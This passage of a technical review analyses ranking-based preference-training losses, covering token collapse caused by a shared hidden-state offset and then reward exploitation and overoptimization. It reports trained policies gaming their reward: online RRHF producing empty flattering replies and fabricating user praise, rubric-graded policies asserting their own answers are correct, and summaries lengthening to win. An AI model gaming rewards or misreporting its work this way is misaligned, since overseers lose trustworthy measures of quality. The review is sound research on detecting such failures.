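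Li and colleagues repeated the training on 17 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and 14 collapsed within six times the standard number of steps. Twelve collapsed onto one token, while Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B cycled through forms of "collision" and "crash". LLaMA-7B, the model that PRO's developers used, was among the 14. Of the three that did not collapse, only Llama-3.2-3B was trained for the full six times the standard number of steps. Training all the weights of Llama-2-7B also led to collapse, at step 250. Li and colleagues had recorded a prediction beforehand that this would happen between steps 200 and 300.

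The definition of collapse is broad. A model counted as collapsed if one token took most of the released probability, even if most of its samples were still readable. Judged by samples alone, 11 of the 17 models collapsed, and the evidence for one of these is just 12 saved samples. In Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, no more than 22% of samples degenerated. The text can also collapse when the preferred responses become more probable, as in Gemma-2-9B, where they gained 0.62 nats per token.

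### A shift with almost no effect on the loss

Li and colleagues traced the collapse to the hidden states. They subtracted the base model's hidden state from the trained model's at each position, then split the difference into an average over all positions and a remainder:

change at position t = b + r_t

They call b the common-mode offset, and it was nearly the same for every response. In six runs, the offsets of individual responses typically had a cosine above 0.97 with the overall average, where 1 means the same direction. For preferred and rejected responses, the cosine was between 0.83 and 0.996.

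The offset raises some token's logit by the same amount at every position. If this boost exceeds the logit gap between that token and the base model's top token, the boosted token can become the most likely one at almost every position. Across 510 training snapshots, no token became the most likely at most positions until its boost exceeded the typical gap. A boost above the typical gap did not always have this effect, however, and in Llama-3.2-3B the text stayed nearly as fluent as before.

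The offset lowers the scores of good and bad responses almost equally, and a common shift in the scores does not change a ranking loss. When Li and colleagues added only the offset from the driving run to the base model, the scores of both kinds of response fell by about 65 nats per token, but the difference between them changed by only about 0.2. In the four collapsed runs they tested, the scores fell by 15 to 65 nats and the difference changed by 0.2 to 2.7.

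A small hidden shift δ changes a response's average log-probability by approximately g · δ, where g averages the response's token vectors minus the vectors the model expected at each position. For a pair, the loss depends only on

(g_better − g_worse) · δ

The average of these differences over the training data gives the single direction in which a small shift changes the average loss. The hidden states of Llama-2-7B have 4,096 dimensions, so a small shift along any of the 4,095 dimensions perpendicular to that direction has almost no effect on the average loss.

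This explains why training doesn't reverse the offset, but not why it grows. Ordinary fine-tuning already creates one. When Li and colleagues trained only on the best responses, the shared offset raised no token's logit by more than 3.4. The ranking loss constantly pushes down the probability of the worse responses, and one way to do this is to give probability to an unrelated token everywhere. This makes the better responses less probable too, but has little effect on the ranking. In the driving run, responses that appeared as wrong choices in more stages of the Plackett–Luce likelihood lost more probability.

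### Four causal tests

Li and colleagues tested whether the offset causes the collapse in four ways:

1. They added only the offset to the base model's hidden states. The repeated token became the most probable one at nearly every position in the rejected responses. Adding only the remainder rarely had this effect.
2. They subtracted the offset before computing the rejected responses' scores during training. Boosting one token everywhere then no longer lowered those scores, and the Llama-2 driving run did not collapse onto a token.
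3. They added the trained offset to an untrained copy of the base model as it generated text. The same token took over on every held-out prompt, while random vectors of the same length had no such effect.
4. They subtracted half of the offset's effect on the logits of the collapsed model. The share of degenerate outputs on 60 prompts fell from 100% to 0%.

These tests are strong evidence that the offset caused the repetition. They also show that the particular token matters little. When Li and colleagues removed only the boost to "textt", the model switched to a rare Cyrillic token, and 22% of its outputs still degenerated. The repair in the fourth test restored normal text, but the model still didn't produce the answer format because it had never learned it.

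They also tested whether the cause was simply that the logits had grown larger. A penalty that reduced the logits' overall scale by a factor of 2.5 still left about 65% of the released probability on one token.

### When each loss stops pushing

Losses differ in how far they separate two responses before they have almost no effect. Li and colleagues measure this by the lead at which a logistic loss pushes with about 1% of the force it has when the scores are equal, which is a lead of 5 in the scaled score. Converted to nats per token, this gives a stopping margin of

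- 5/β for an average log-probability multiplied by β
- 5/(β · length) for a sum multiplied by β

The table gives the values for a 50-token response. For RRHF and SLiC-HF, they are the margins at which the loss reaches zero.

| Loss | Stopping margin, nats per token |
|---|---|
| RRHF | 0 |
| SLiC-HF | 0.02 |
| LiPO, β = 0.05 | 2 |
| PRO's ranking term, without the temperature | 5 |
| Li and colleagues' main UltraFeedback setting, β = 0.12 | 42 |

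For LiPO, the lead is relative to the reference model. A lead of 42 has to come almost entirely from making the worse response less probable. In the UltraFeedback experiments, the typical gap between the base model's most probable token and the token it collapsed onto was 17.5 nats. A loss that keeps increasing the lead until it reaches 42 can therefore continue well past collapse.

Li and colleagues compared several losses on the same UltraFeedback pairs. The table shows the share of released probability that went to one token, the share of repetitive or nearly empty samples, and how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's sample higher than the starting model's.

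| Loss and starting model | Stopping margin | On one token | Degenerate samples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, β = 0.12, Llama-2-7B | 42 | 97% | 99% | 25% |
| The same with a reference model | 42 | 86% | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO, Llama-2-7B | 2.4 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 3.0 | 2.5% | 1.3% | 63% |
| SimPO, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, three times the training | 3.0 | 2.7% | 0% | 34% |
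| DPO, Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 4% | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, Llama-2-7B, three times the training | 0.3 | 4% | 1% | 66% |

Adding a reference model to the loss did not prevent the collapse, so something else must protect DPO. Li and colleagues attribute this protection to DPO's low stopping margin, which is only about 0.3 here because the responses in this dataset averaged 182 tokens.

SimPO damaged the Llama-2 base model differently. The model rarely repeated itself but produced strings of unrelated words, which repetition counts miss. The offset alone did not reproduce this. When training started from a fine-tuned model and used SimPO's official settings, the standard amount of training improved the text, but three times as much made it worse than before. With three times the training and all weights updated, SimPO also caused repetition in two base models, where 80% and 86% of samples degenerated.

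The appendix to *ECHO* varies β over a wide range. With averaged scores, more than 95% of the released probability went to one token whenever the stopping margin exceeded 17.5, which corresponds to a β below about 0.29. At β = 1 and β = 10, the probability did not concentrate this way, but the text still degraded into improbable strings of words. When the models always chose the most probable next token, every run with averaged scores produced repetition on at least 78% of prompts, compared with at most 37% for runs with summed scores.

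The stopping margin can't explain all of this. Training on averaged scores with β = 10 damaged the text, while DPO improved it, even though their margins were close (0.5 and 0.3). Lowering DPO's β to 0.0003 in the sweep raised the margin to about 92 for a typical response, but the offset's boost still never exceeded the gap. Summing over tokens seems to offer some protection of its own. The stopping margin therefore predicts collapse onto one token, when scores are averages, better than it predicts text quality in general.

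### How far the results apply to PRO

PRO does not scale down its scores, so its β is effectively 1, about eight times the value in the main collapsed runs. Its stopping margin of 5 is well below the 17.5 at which the UltraFeedback runs collapsed onto one token. The run with β = 1 is more relevant because, for pairs, its loss is PRO's ranking term without the temperature. In that run the text degraded without concentrating on one token. This agrees with PRO's ablation, in which BLEU fell sharply once Song and colleagues removed both the temperature and the supervised term. Li and colleagues did not test PRO with both included.

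PRO's temperature may not always reduce the risk. For two responses, the stopping margin becomes 5 divided by the reward gap. In the running example, this is 1.7 nats per token for A and D but 50 for the near-tie between A and B. Because the push on a near-tie is weak, the larger margin would matter only with long training or many such pairs.

Li and colleagues also did not test RRHF, SLiC-HF or LiPO. The low stopping margins of RRHF and SLiC-HF suggest little risk of this kind of collapse, and both also have a supervised term. LiPO uses summed log-ratios, as DPO does, and DPO did not collapse, although Liu and colleagues used half of DPO's usual β. Most of the *ECHO* runs also began from base models without instruction training, and most settings had only one run.

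### Remedies

Adding a supervised term greatly changed the generated text, but probability remained concentrated on the driving data. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B after three times the standard training. DPO-Positive penalizes the policy if the preferred response becomes less probable than under the reference model, and N-DPO keeps the average log-probabilities of all the responses near their reference values.

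| Addition to the ranking loss | On one token | Degenerate samples | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised term, weight 1 | 71% | 2% | 97% |
| N-DPO | 78% | 18% | 96% |
| DPO-Positive | 81% | 24% | 96% |
| Supervised term and control of the offset | 20% | 6–12% | 95% |

Training with the supervised term produced the fewest degenerate samples, even though one rare token still received 71% of the released probability. Li and colleagues explain that such a term can move the problem past the end of the answer, where the term has no effect. A user may never see the damage if generation stops when the answer ends.

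Their own remedy subtracts the offset when computing the rejected responses' scores. It also penalizes either the offset's length or the largest boost the offset gives to any token, or both. They tested this with a supervised term on four base models, using up to three times the standard amount of training. None of the models collapsed, no token received more than 20% of the released probability, and the most common token was an ordinary one, such as a full stop. With six times the standard amount, probability in the OLMo models still shifted to punctuation and early endings. A further penalty fixed this in OLMo-3 but not in OLMo-2.

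On UltraFeedback, the supervised term alone worked about as well as the full remedy, which also controls the offset. The policy with the supervised term alone won 64% of comparisons against the base model, and the policy with the full remedy won 65%. Reducing the supervised weight from 1 to 0.1 in the full remedy lowered its win rate to 52%. A version that hid and penalized the offset but had no supervised term won only 17%. These results favour using the simple supervised term for ordinary chat data.

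*SLIME* (2026) combines a supervised term with a limit on how far the policy can suppress a bad response. For each token in the rejected response, its penalty is

softplus(−log π(token) − δ)^p, where softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z)

This is close to zero for reasonably probable tokens and grows quickly for very improbable ones. The rationale is that rejected responses often contain valid grammar and partly correct reasoning, which the policy should keep. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead examines which replacements for DPO's KL divergence would stop both probabilities from tending to zero.

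Monitoring the tokens that the offset boosts most could also help. In seven of nine collapsing models, the token that eventually took over was already among the top eight, sometimes 1,200 steps earlier. Ranking accuracy did not provide this early signal. However, Li and colleagues found the signal in completed runs and have not yet used it to stop a run before it collapses.

### Ranking accuracy and text quality

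Li and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with text quality across 17 UltraFeedback runs of Llama-2-7B, a different set from the 17 base models. The better a run ranked unseen pairs, the less often a separate reward model scored its text above the base model's. The rank correlation was −0.78, and −0.79 with another reward model.

The correlation mostly reflects two groups of runs. Six runs, including all three with DPO, ordered 63% to 66% of pairs correctly and won 52% to 68% of comparisons. The other 11 ordered 67% to 76% correctly but won only 6% to 26%. Losses that pushed harder improved the ranking but also moved more probability away from tokens that were likely under the base model, so better ranking need not harm the text by itself.

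An earlier study, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), seems to show the opposite problem. Most of the public chat models it tested on common preference datasets gave the preferred response the higher probability less than 60% of the time. Zephyr-7B, trained with DPO, ranked 42% of pairs from one dataset correctly by total log-probability and 54% by average log-probability. Chen and colleagues calculated that a perfectly optimized model would typically have reached 98% or 99%.

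DPO rarely corrected a wrong order in their own experiments on the Helpful and Harmless data. When a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters reached its lowest validation loss, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ordered wrongly. Chen and colleagues prove why this is hard. If the reference model favours the worse response by c nats, the policy orders the pair correctly only when DPO's loss on it is at most

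−log σ(βc)

In the running example, the reference model assigns D a log-probability 48 nats higher than A. With β = 0.05, the DPO loss on this pair would have to fall from 0.69 at the start of training to 0.09 before A became more probable than D. By then, the weight on the pair's gradient would have shrunk to about a sixth of its initial value.

The two studies agree more than their headline results suggest. The 99.5% accuracy in *ECHO* comes from driving lists with a clear order, and from a loss that trains the same average log-probability that the test measures. On UltraFeedback, Li and colleagues' base model ordered 60% of pairs correctly. DPO raised this only to 63%, consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that DPO barely improves ranking. Losses with averaged scores and no reference model raised accuracy to as much as 76%, but the text got worse.

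Chen and colleagues had also seen ranking and text quality diverge. During DPO training of the Pythia model, its ranking accuracy and its win rate as judged by GPT-4 rose together while the weights were close to their starting values. As the weights moved further away, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still decreasing. The collapsed runs in *ECHO* fit the later stage of this pattern, and its DPO runs, which ranked slightly better and produced better text, fit the earlier stage.

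## Does using only the ordering prevent reward exploitation?

The policies that collapsed onto one token had learned a correct ordering, so their failure did not come from errors in a reward model. Reward exploitation does, and it can leave the text perfectly fluent. There is a plausible argument that RRHF and SLiC-HF avoid it:

1. Exploitation depends on extreme reward values, because training favours whatever scores highest by the largest amount.
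2. An ordering discards those values, so an absurdly high reward counts for no more than first place.
3. The candidates are fixed before training, so the policy can't search for new text that fools the reward model.

Yuan and colleagues relied on part of this reasoning when they left the KL penalty out of RRHF, arguing that the penalty has no role when all the samples come from the model before training. The argument applies less well to LiPO-λ and to PRO with its temperature, both of which also use reward values.

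### Errors can win without extreme values

Best-of-n sampling uses only the ordering, since it returns the top-ranked response, but it can still exploit a reward model. Suppose that 99% of a policy's responses have rewards equal to their real quality, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 1% contain a trick that always earns the top reward, although their real quality is −2.

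| Samples n | Chance that the trick is chosen | Average real quality of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.91 |
| 8 | 8% | 1.16 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.21 |
| 32 | 28% | 0.95 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.28 |

Quality rises until about 16 samples and then falls, while the average reward keeps rising. The table would be the same whether the trick earned a reward of 10 or 10,000.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this effect with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They used its labels to train a second, imperfect reward model, then optimized against the imperfect one and tracked the gold score. They measured overoptimization for reinforcement learning and best-of-n, and fitted a different formula to each. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, when exploitation occurs,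 best-of-n has a threshold beyond which more samples lower the true reward.

Best-of-n can move only a limited distance from the reference model. That limit does not apply to a policy trained with a ranking loss, so the policy may move further.

### What an ordering does with a mistaken reward

In the running example, D is the worst response, with a reward of −1.0. If the reward model mistakenly gave it 2.1, the ordering would change from A, B, C, D to D, A, B, C. RRHF's loss would then raise D's average log-probability with a weight of 3, whereas before it had no effect on it. The loss would lower the average log-probabilities of B and C with weights of 1 and 3, and A's upward weight would fall from 2 to 1. The supervised term would train on D instead of A.

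A reward of 2,100 would have the same effect. But a small error that changes the ordering has as much effect as a large one, so raising B's reward by slightly more than 0.1 would make B the supervised target.

Using only the ordering limits the effect of a reward model error within each list, but these effects can still add up across lists. If the reward model overrates a phrase everywhere, thousands of updates can make the language model more likely to produce it.

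### RRHF with fresh samples

Yuan and colleagues tested RRHF with candidates from different stages of training, keeping the loss and the reward model the same. The runs below started from Alpaca, and each list contained four sampled responses and the two from the dataset. The iterated version trained a policy, drew new samples from it, and trained again. The online version replaced the sampling policy every 32 steps.

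| Source of the samples | Average of the best reward in each list | Policy's reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | −1.18 | 14.34 |
| Starting model, sampled once | −0.95 | −1.02 | 14.75 |
| Iterated, second round | −0.77 | −0.96 | 14.31 |
| Iterated, third round | −0.65 | −0.94 | 14.51 |
| Online | | 0.34 | 63.78 |
| Online with a KL penalty | | −0.86 | 19.76 |

The second round seems to have genuinely improved the policy. Annotators compared 100 pairs of outputs from the first two rounds. They preferred the second-round output in ten pairs and the first-round output in none, and rated the other 90 as ties. The third round barely raised the reward, although its candidates had improved again.

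The online run is the clearest evidence against the argument, because using only the ordering did not prevent exploitation once the policy could supply new candidates. The loss never used a reward value, yet the policy's reward rose by 1.36 over the offline version, perplexity more than quadrupled, and the replies became friendly and empty.

Frequent resampling may even exaggerate a trick. The ranking compares samples with one another, so when every sample contains thanks and reassurance, the one that uses them most effectively ranks first. The model trained on that ranking then generates the next samples. The offline runs lasted about 3,600 steps, and an online run of that length would repeat this cycle more than 100 times, compared with once or twice for the iterated version.

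The policies also learned to invent praise. After finishing a reply, they would ask whether the response had been harmless and helpful, then write an approving answer from the user. Yuan and colleagues describe this as usual for the online version. They cut test responses off at the first new speaker label, so the invented praise did not count towards the reported rewards, but they did not cut the training responses when calculating their rewards. If they also left the candidates uncut when ranking them, a reply with invented praise could still rank first and become the target of the supervised term.

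Cutting replies at speaker labels would also miss cases where the model writes both sides of an exchange without labels. In the example Yuan and colleagues give from the online run, a single reply contains both a thank-you and the response to it.

The KL penalty removed most of the extra reward. The reward was still higher than the offline result, and the perplexity of 19.76 was slightly below that of the human-preferred responses in the dataset. Yuan and colleagues considered this version satisfactory, but they published no human evaluation of it, so some of the remaining extra reward could also come from exploitation.

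Perplexity did not reveal exploitation in their experiment on film reviews, where the reward came from a sentiment classifier:

| Training | Reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Before RRHF | 0.539 | 35.47 |
| RRHF, sampled once | 0.861 | 32.08 |
| RRHF, online | 0.990 | 32.08 |
| RRHF, online with a KL penalty of 0.1 | 0.635 | 32.09 |

The online policy had learned to call almost any film great and highly recommend it, often twice in a row. A stock sentence like this is fluent, so a fluency measure is unlikely to penalize it. The measurement is also doubtful because the perplexities of the three RRHF versions are so close for such different texts. The KL penalty removed nearly four-fifths of the online policy's gain in reward.

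### Overoptimization on fixed comparisons

The offline RRHF results fit the idea that fixed candidates limit exploitation, but a policy trained on fixed data can still get worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained policies on 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries, with no reward model and no new samples. They compared DPO's logistic loss, IPO's squared loss and SLiC's margin loss, each applied to the difference between two log-ratio scores.

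They fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, then trained each with every loss at seven values of β for one pass over the data. They also evaluated checkpoints during training. They used GPT-4 to compare each policy's summaries of 256 posts with the dataset's summaries.

For all three losses, win rates first rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. When β was low, which allows more movement, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked within the first quarter of the data. Their summaries then got worse, even though training had not yet repeated any comparison.

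SLiC and DPO behaved much alike, so replacing the logistic loss with a margin loss did not prevent the decline. IPO moved less far from the reference policy for the same β and was less prone to the decline. The 1-billion-parameter policies deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest IPO policy showed little or no decline. With 256 posts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about three points, so a small dip in a single curve could be noise. The evidence for the decline is that it recurred across losses and model sizes. DPO and SLiC also declined with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the Helpful and Harmless data.

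Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with a formula from the earlier work on reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

For positive b, this formula peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and then declines. Its fit had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the results are stronger evidence for a rise and fall than for this formula.

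Within each model size, neither training loss nor accuracy on preference pairs predicted the win rate, so a developer who tracked only those two measures would not have noticed the decline.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit because it treats the policy's own log-ratio as a reward. Rafailov and colleagues argue that the comparisons leave this implicit reward largely undetermined. Suppose one annotator prefers y₁ to y₂, another prefers y₂ to y₁, and nobody has judged y₃. If the reference model favours neither y₁ nor y₂, DPO's loss is lowest for any policy that makes those two equally probable. One such policy gives each of them a probability of 0.5, and another gives nearly all the probability to y₃. In the second case, y₁ and y₂ both lose probability, as in the common shift described earlier, and it goes to a response of unknown quality.

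They also trained a small network on a tree of action sequences, using a single preference between two of the sequences. All three losses moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the preference data, often to only a few of them. Repeated DPO runs distributed the probability differently, as expected if many solutions have the same loss.

Some of this movement is useful, because a policy can't improve without writing something new. In the language-model experiments, win rates rose at first while the log-probability of the preferred summaries fell, but problems appeared when the log-probability kept falling.

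These results apply only partly to SLiC-HF, because the SLiC loss here used log-ratios and had no supervised term, and other models had written the summaries. SLiC-HF does have a supervised term, which the theorem behind RPO suggests should reduce this kind of drift, but its summaries still grew longer during training on human comparisons.

### Rewards built from rankings

More recent work has brought orderings back into online reinforcement learning. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses reward models that compare two responses in words before choosing one. Earlier methods turned the probability of that choice into a reward. RRC instead gives each response one point for every other sampled response it beats. A variant counts wins against a small set of "anchor" responses from a fixed reference policy.

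The rewards then go into GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which replaces PPO's value model with the average reward of the responses to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of those rewards.

Win counts probably do not reflect the size of quality differences when sampled responses are ranked consistently, although Wang and colleagues argue that they do. Eight responses ranked this way always get 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 wins, which GRPO converts to values from +1.53 to −1.53. Eight near-identical responses therefore produce the same training signal as eight very different ones. Comparing responses with anchors avoids this, because several responses can beat the same number of anchors.

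The method improved results on outside benchmarks. With 8-billion-parameter reward models and a Llama policy that reasoned before answering, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 35.8% with probabilities as rewards, 38.7% with wins among the samples, and 39.4% with wins against anchors. Taking the majority of eight judgements per comparison raised the last two figures to 40.0% and 41.3%.

The gain can't be attributed to discarding magnitudes alone, because the baseline compared each response with only one other, while RRC used several comparisons. The results show that ranking-based rewards can work well, but Wang and colleagues did not track quality against reward over a long run, so we can't conclude that these rewards resist exploitation.

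de Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026), in *Follow the Winners*, give a more precise account of what an ordering protects against. They treat policy training as inference: given that some attempts ranked above others, which policy probably produced the better ones? With a Plackett–Luce model of two attempts, this leads to DPO's objective. With another model, which identifies only a single winner, an approximation leads to GRPO.

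Their own method stores past attempts, repeatedly draws C of them at random, and fine-tunes the policy on the K with the highest rewards. It does not use the Plackett–Luce loss.

They then ask how each method values an attempt whose reward varies randomly. Suppose the attempt has a true average reward of μ and random variation with standard deviation σ, while the stored attempts have an average of μ₀ and a standard deviation of σ₀. Under the two-response Plackett–Luce model, the attempt is effectively worth

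μ₀ + (μ − μ₀) · σ₀ / √(σ₀² + σ²)

With μ₀ = 0 and σ₀ = 1, an attempt whose reward has mean −1 and standard deviation σ = 3 counts as −0.32. Noise can move a bad attempt closer to average but not above it. If training instead weights attempts by e raised to their reward, the same noise adds σ²/2 = 4.5, so the attempt counts as 3.5, well above average.

Using only the ordering limits the influence of random extreme rewards. In a test with occasional enormous rewards, GRPO became unstable and failed to find the best option, while DPO and Follow the Winners remained stable.

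But an ordering also discards the sizes of the rewards, which could be used to average out the noise. In another test, one option's reward averaged 10 and a much noisier option's averaged 0. If the better option hardly varies, the noisy one beats it 16% of the time when the noisy one's standard deviation is 10, and 46% of the time when that standard deviation is 100. As the noise grew, both rank-based methods drifted towards choosing at random. GRPO, which uses the average, kept finding the better option as long as de Vries and colleagues reduced its learning rate.

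This analysis covers random errors, not a phrase that the reward model overrates every time.

Another weakness of orderings, exposed by the language-model tests, is that something always ranks first, even if everything in the list is bad. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, de Vries and colleagues drew five stored attempts at a time. Training on the best one or two worked about as well as PPO and GRPO. With the best three, the success rate peaked at around 40% and then collapsed. The rewards were nearly all-or-nothing, so whenever fewer than three of the five attempts had succeeded, the method trained the policy on at least one failure. This happens in 68% of draws if 40% of the stored attempts are successes, and in 94% if 20% are.

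On a question-answering task with a search tool, their method reached 35.5% accuracy, compared with published results of 32.5% for PPO and 33.6% for GRPO. A program checked the answers in both tasks, so neither test shows what would happen with a learned reward model that the policy could exploit.

Exploitation can also give every response to a prompt the same score, leaving nothing to rank. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a language model scored responses against a list of criteria, and policies learned to claim that their own answers were correct or met the criteria. These claims closely resemble the invented praise in RRHF. A keyword search flagged them in 3,082 of 4,096 responses after 600 steps of reinforcement learning. For 41.2% of prompts, all eight responses received full marks. The training used scores rather than orderings, but an ordering derived from those scores would have been arbitrary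 or empty for these prompts.

### How the four methods measured success

Whether exploitation shows up depends on who measures the result. The main experiments on the four methods used different checks:

| Method | Source of the training order | Main automatic measure | Other judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | Reward model | The same reward model | People |
| SLiC-HF | Ranking model | The same ranking model | People |
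| PRO | Human choices; a reward model for longer lists | A second reward model | People and GPT-4 |
| LiPO | Ranking model | The same ranking model | PaLM 2 and people |

The run that produced empty replies was RRHF's best result by a wide margin on its main measure. Yuan and colleagues discovered the problem by reading the output. Their human evaluations support RRHF only in its offline and iterated forms, because they covered no other policies.

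PRO's second reward model is a better safeguard. Song and colleagues also passed its scores through a sigmoid function to keep occasional extreme values from distorting the average, much as an ordering limits the effect of outliers in training. But the sigmoid could not correct a consistent preference for the wrong kind of answer.

Their ablation may show reward exploitation. When they removed the supervised term in the experiment with two responses per prompt, the reward on harmlessness prompts rose from 62.96 to 67.20, while BLEU fell from 12.05 to 6.94. The lower BLEU score alone doesn't show that the answers were worse, and nobody compared them by hand, so it's unclear whether this was exploitation.

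Liu and colleagues added PaLM 2 as a judge of LiPO specifically because a policy might earn artificially high scores from the model that ranked its training data. The two judges did disagree about the absolute level:

| LiPO-λ policy | Ranking model | PaLM 2 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 770 million parameters | 90.60% | 68.26% | 22 |
| Reddit, 11 billion parameters | 97.32% | 83.79% | 14 |
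| Dialogue, 770 million parameters | 92.60% | 47.90% | 45 |
| Dialogue, 11 billion parameters | 98.27% | 69.81% | 28 |

The difference may not come only from exploitation, since the two judges may favor different kinds of responses or one may be less consistent. The larger policies also scored higher with both judges and had smaller differences, whereas we would expect larger differences if higher scores from the ranking model came mainly from exploitation. Across LiPO's seven losses, the two judges broadly agreed on which policies were better. The ranking model's win rates clearly overstate quality, but the improvements were at least partly real.

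None of the four original papers plots an independent measure of quality against distance from the starting model, as both Gao and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues did. Each mostly evaluates finished policies or selected checkpoints. These evaluations can show that a policy improved overall, but not whether it had already passed its best point.

### Did SLiC-HF exploit length?

Reward models often give longer answers higher scores, and this exploit is easy to measure. SLiC-HF's summaries grew from about 24 words to 38, while the human-written references averaged 27. *AutoRule* (2025) cites earlier work in which PPO with length as its only reward performed about as well as PPO with a learned reward model.

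The growth also shows that a policy can go beyond its fixed candidates. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, outputs from the policy fine-tuned on the best of eight samples averaged only 28 words. If the winning samples were about that long, SLiC-HF's outputs averaged about ten words more than the winners, although all its candidates came from the starting model. A ranking loss can cause this because it rewards the difference between winners and losers. If the winners tend to be longer, the loss can keep falling as the policy favours length more strongly.

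A model that writes longer summaries than the preferred examples may not be exploiting the reward, because a longer summary can contain more of what the reader needs. SLiC-HF kept its advantage over the fine-tuned policies when the summaries compared were of similar length relative to the reference. Raters also judged 96.6% of its summaries factual, compared with 94.9% for both fine-tuned policies and 94.2% for the references. These differences are small, but they give no sign that SLiC-HF padded its summaries with invented details.

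SLiC-HF's advantage over PPO largely disappeared after controlling for length, although its summaries averaged only about four words more (37 against 33). Raters may have preferred the longer summaries because they contained more information, or simply because they were longer.

Rafailov and colleagues also tested how well length alone predicted a policy's log-ratio for its own summaries. It was a much better predictor for the 1-billion-parameter models than for the larger ones, and a better one when a high β kept the policy near the reference model. They suggest that a policy with little capacity, or one kept near the reference model, learns the simplest feature of the preferred responses first. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with a correction for length. This changed the balance between win rate and KL divergence, but the win rate still rose and then fell, so the policy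 had overlearned more than length.
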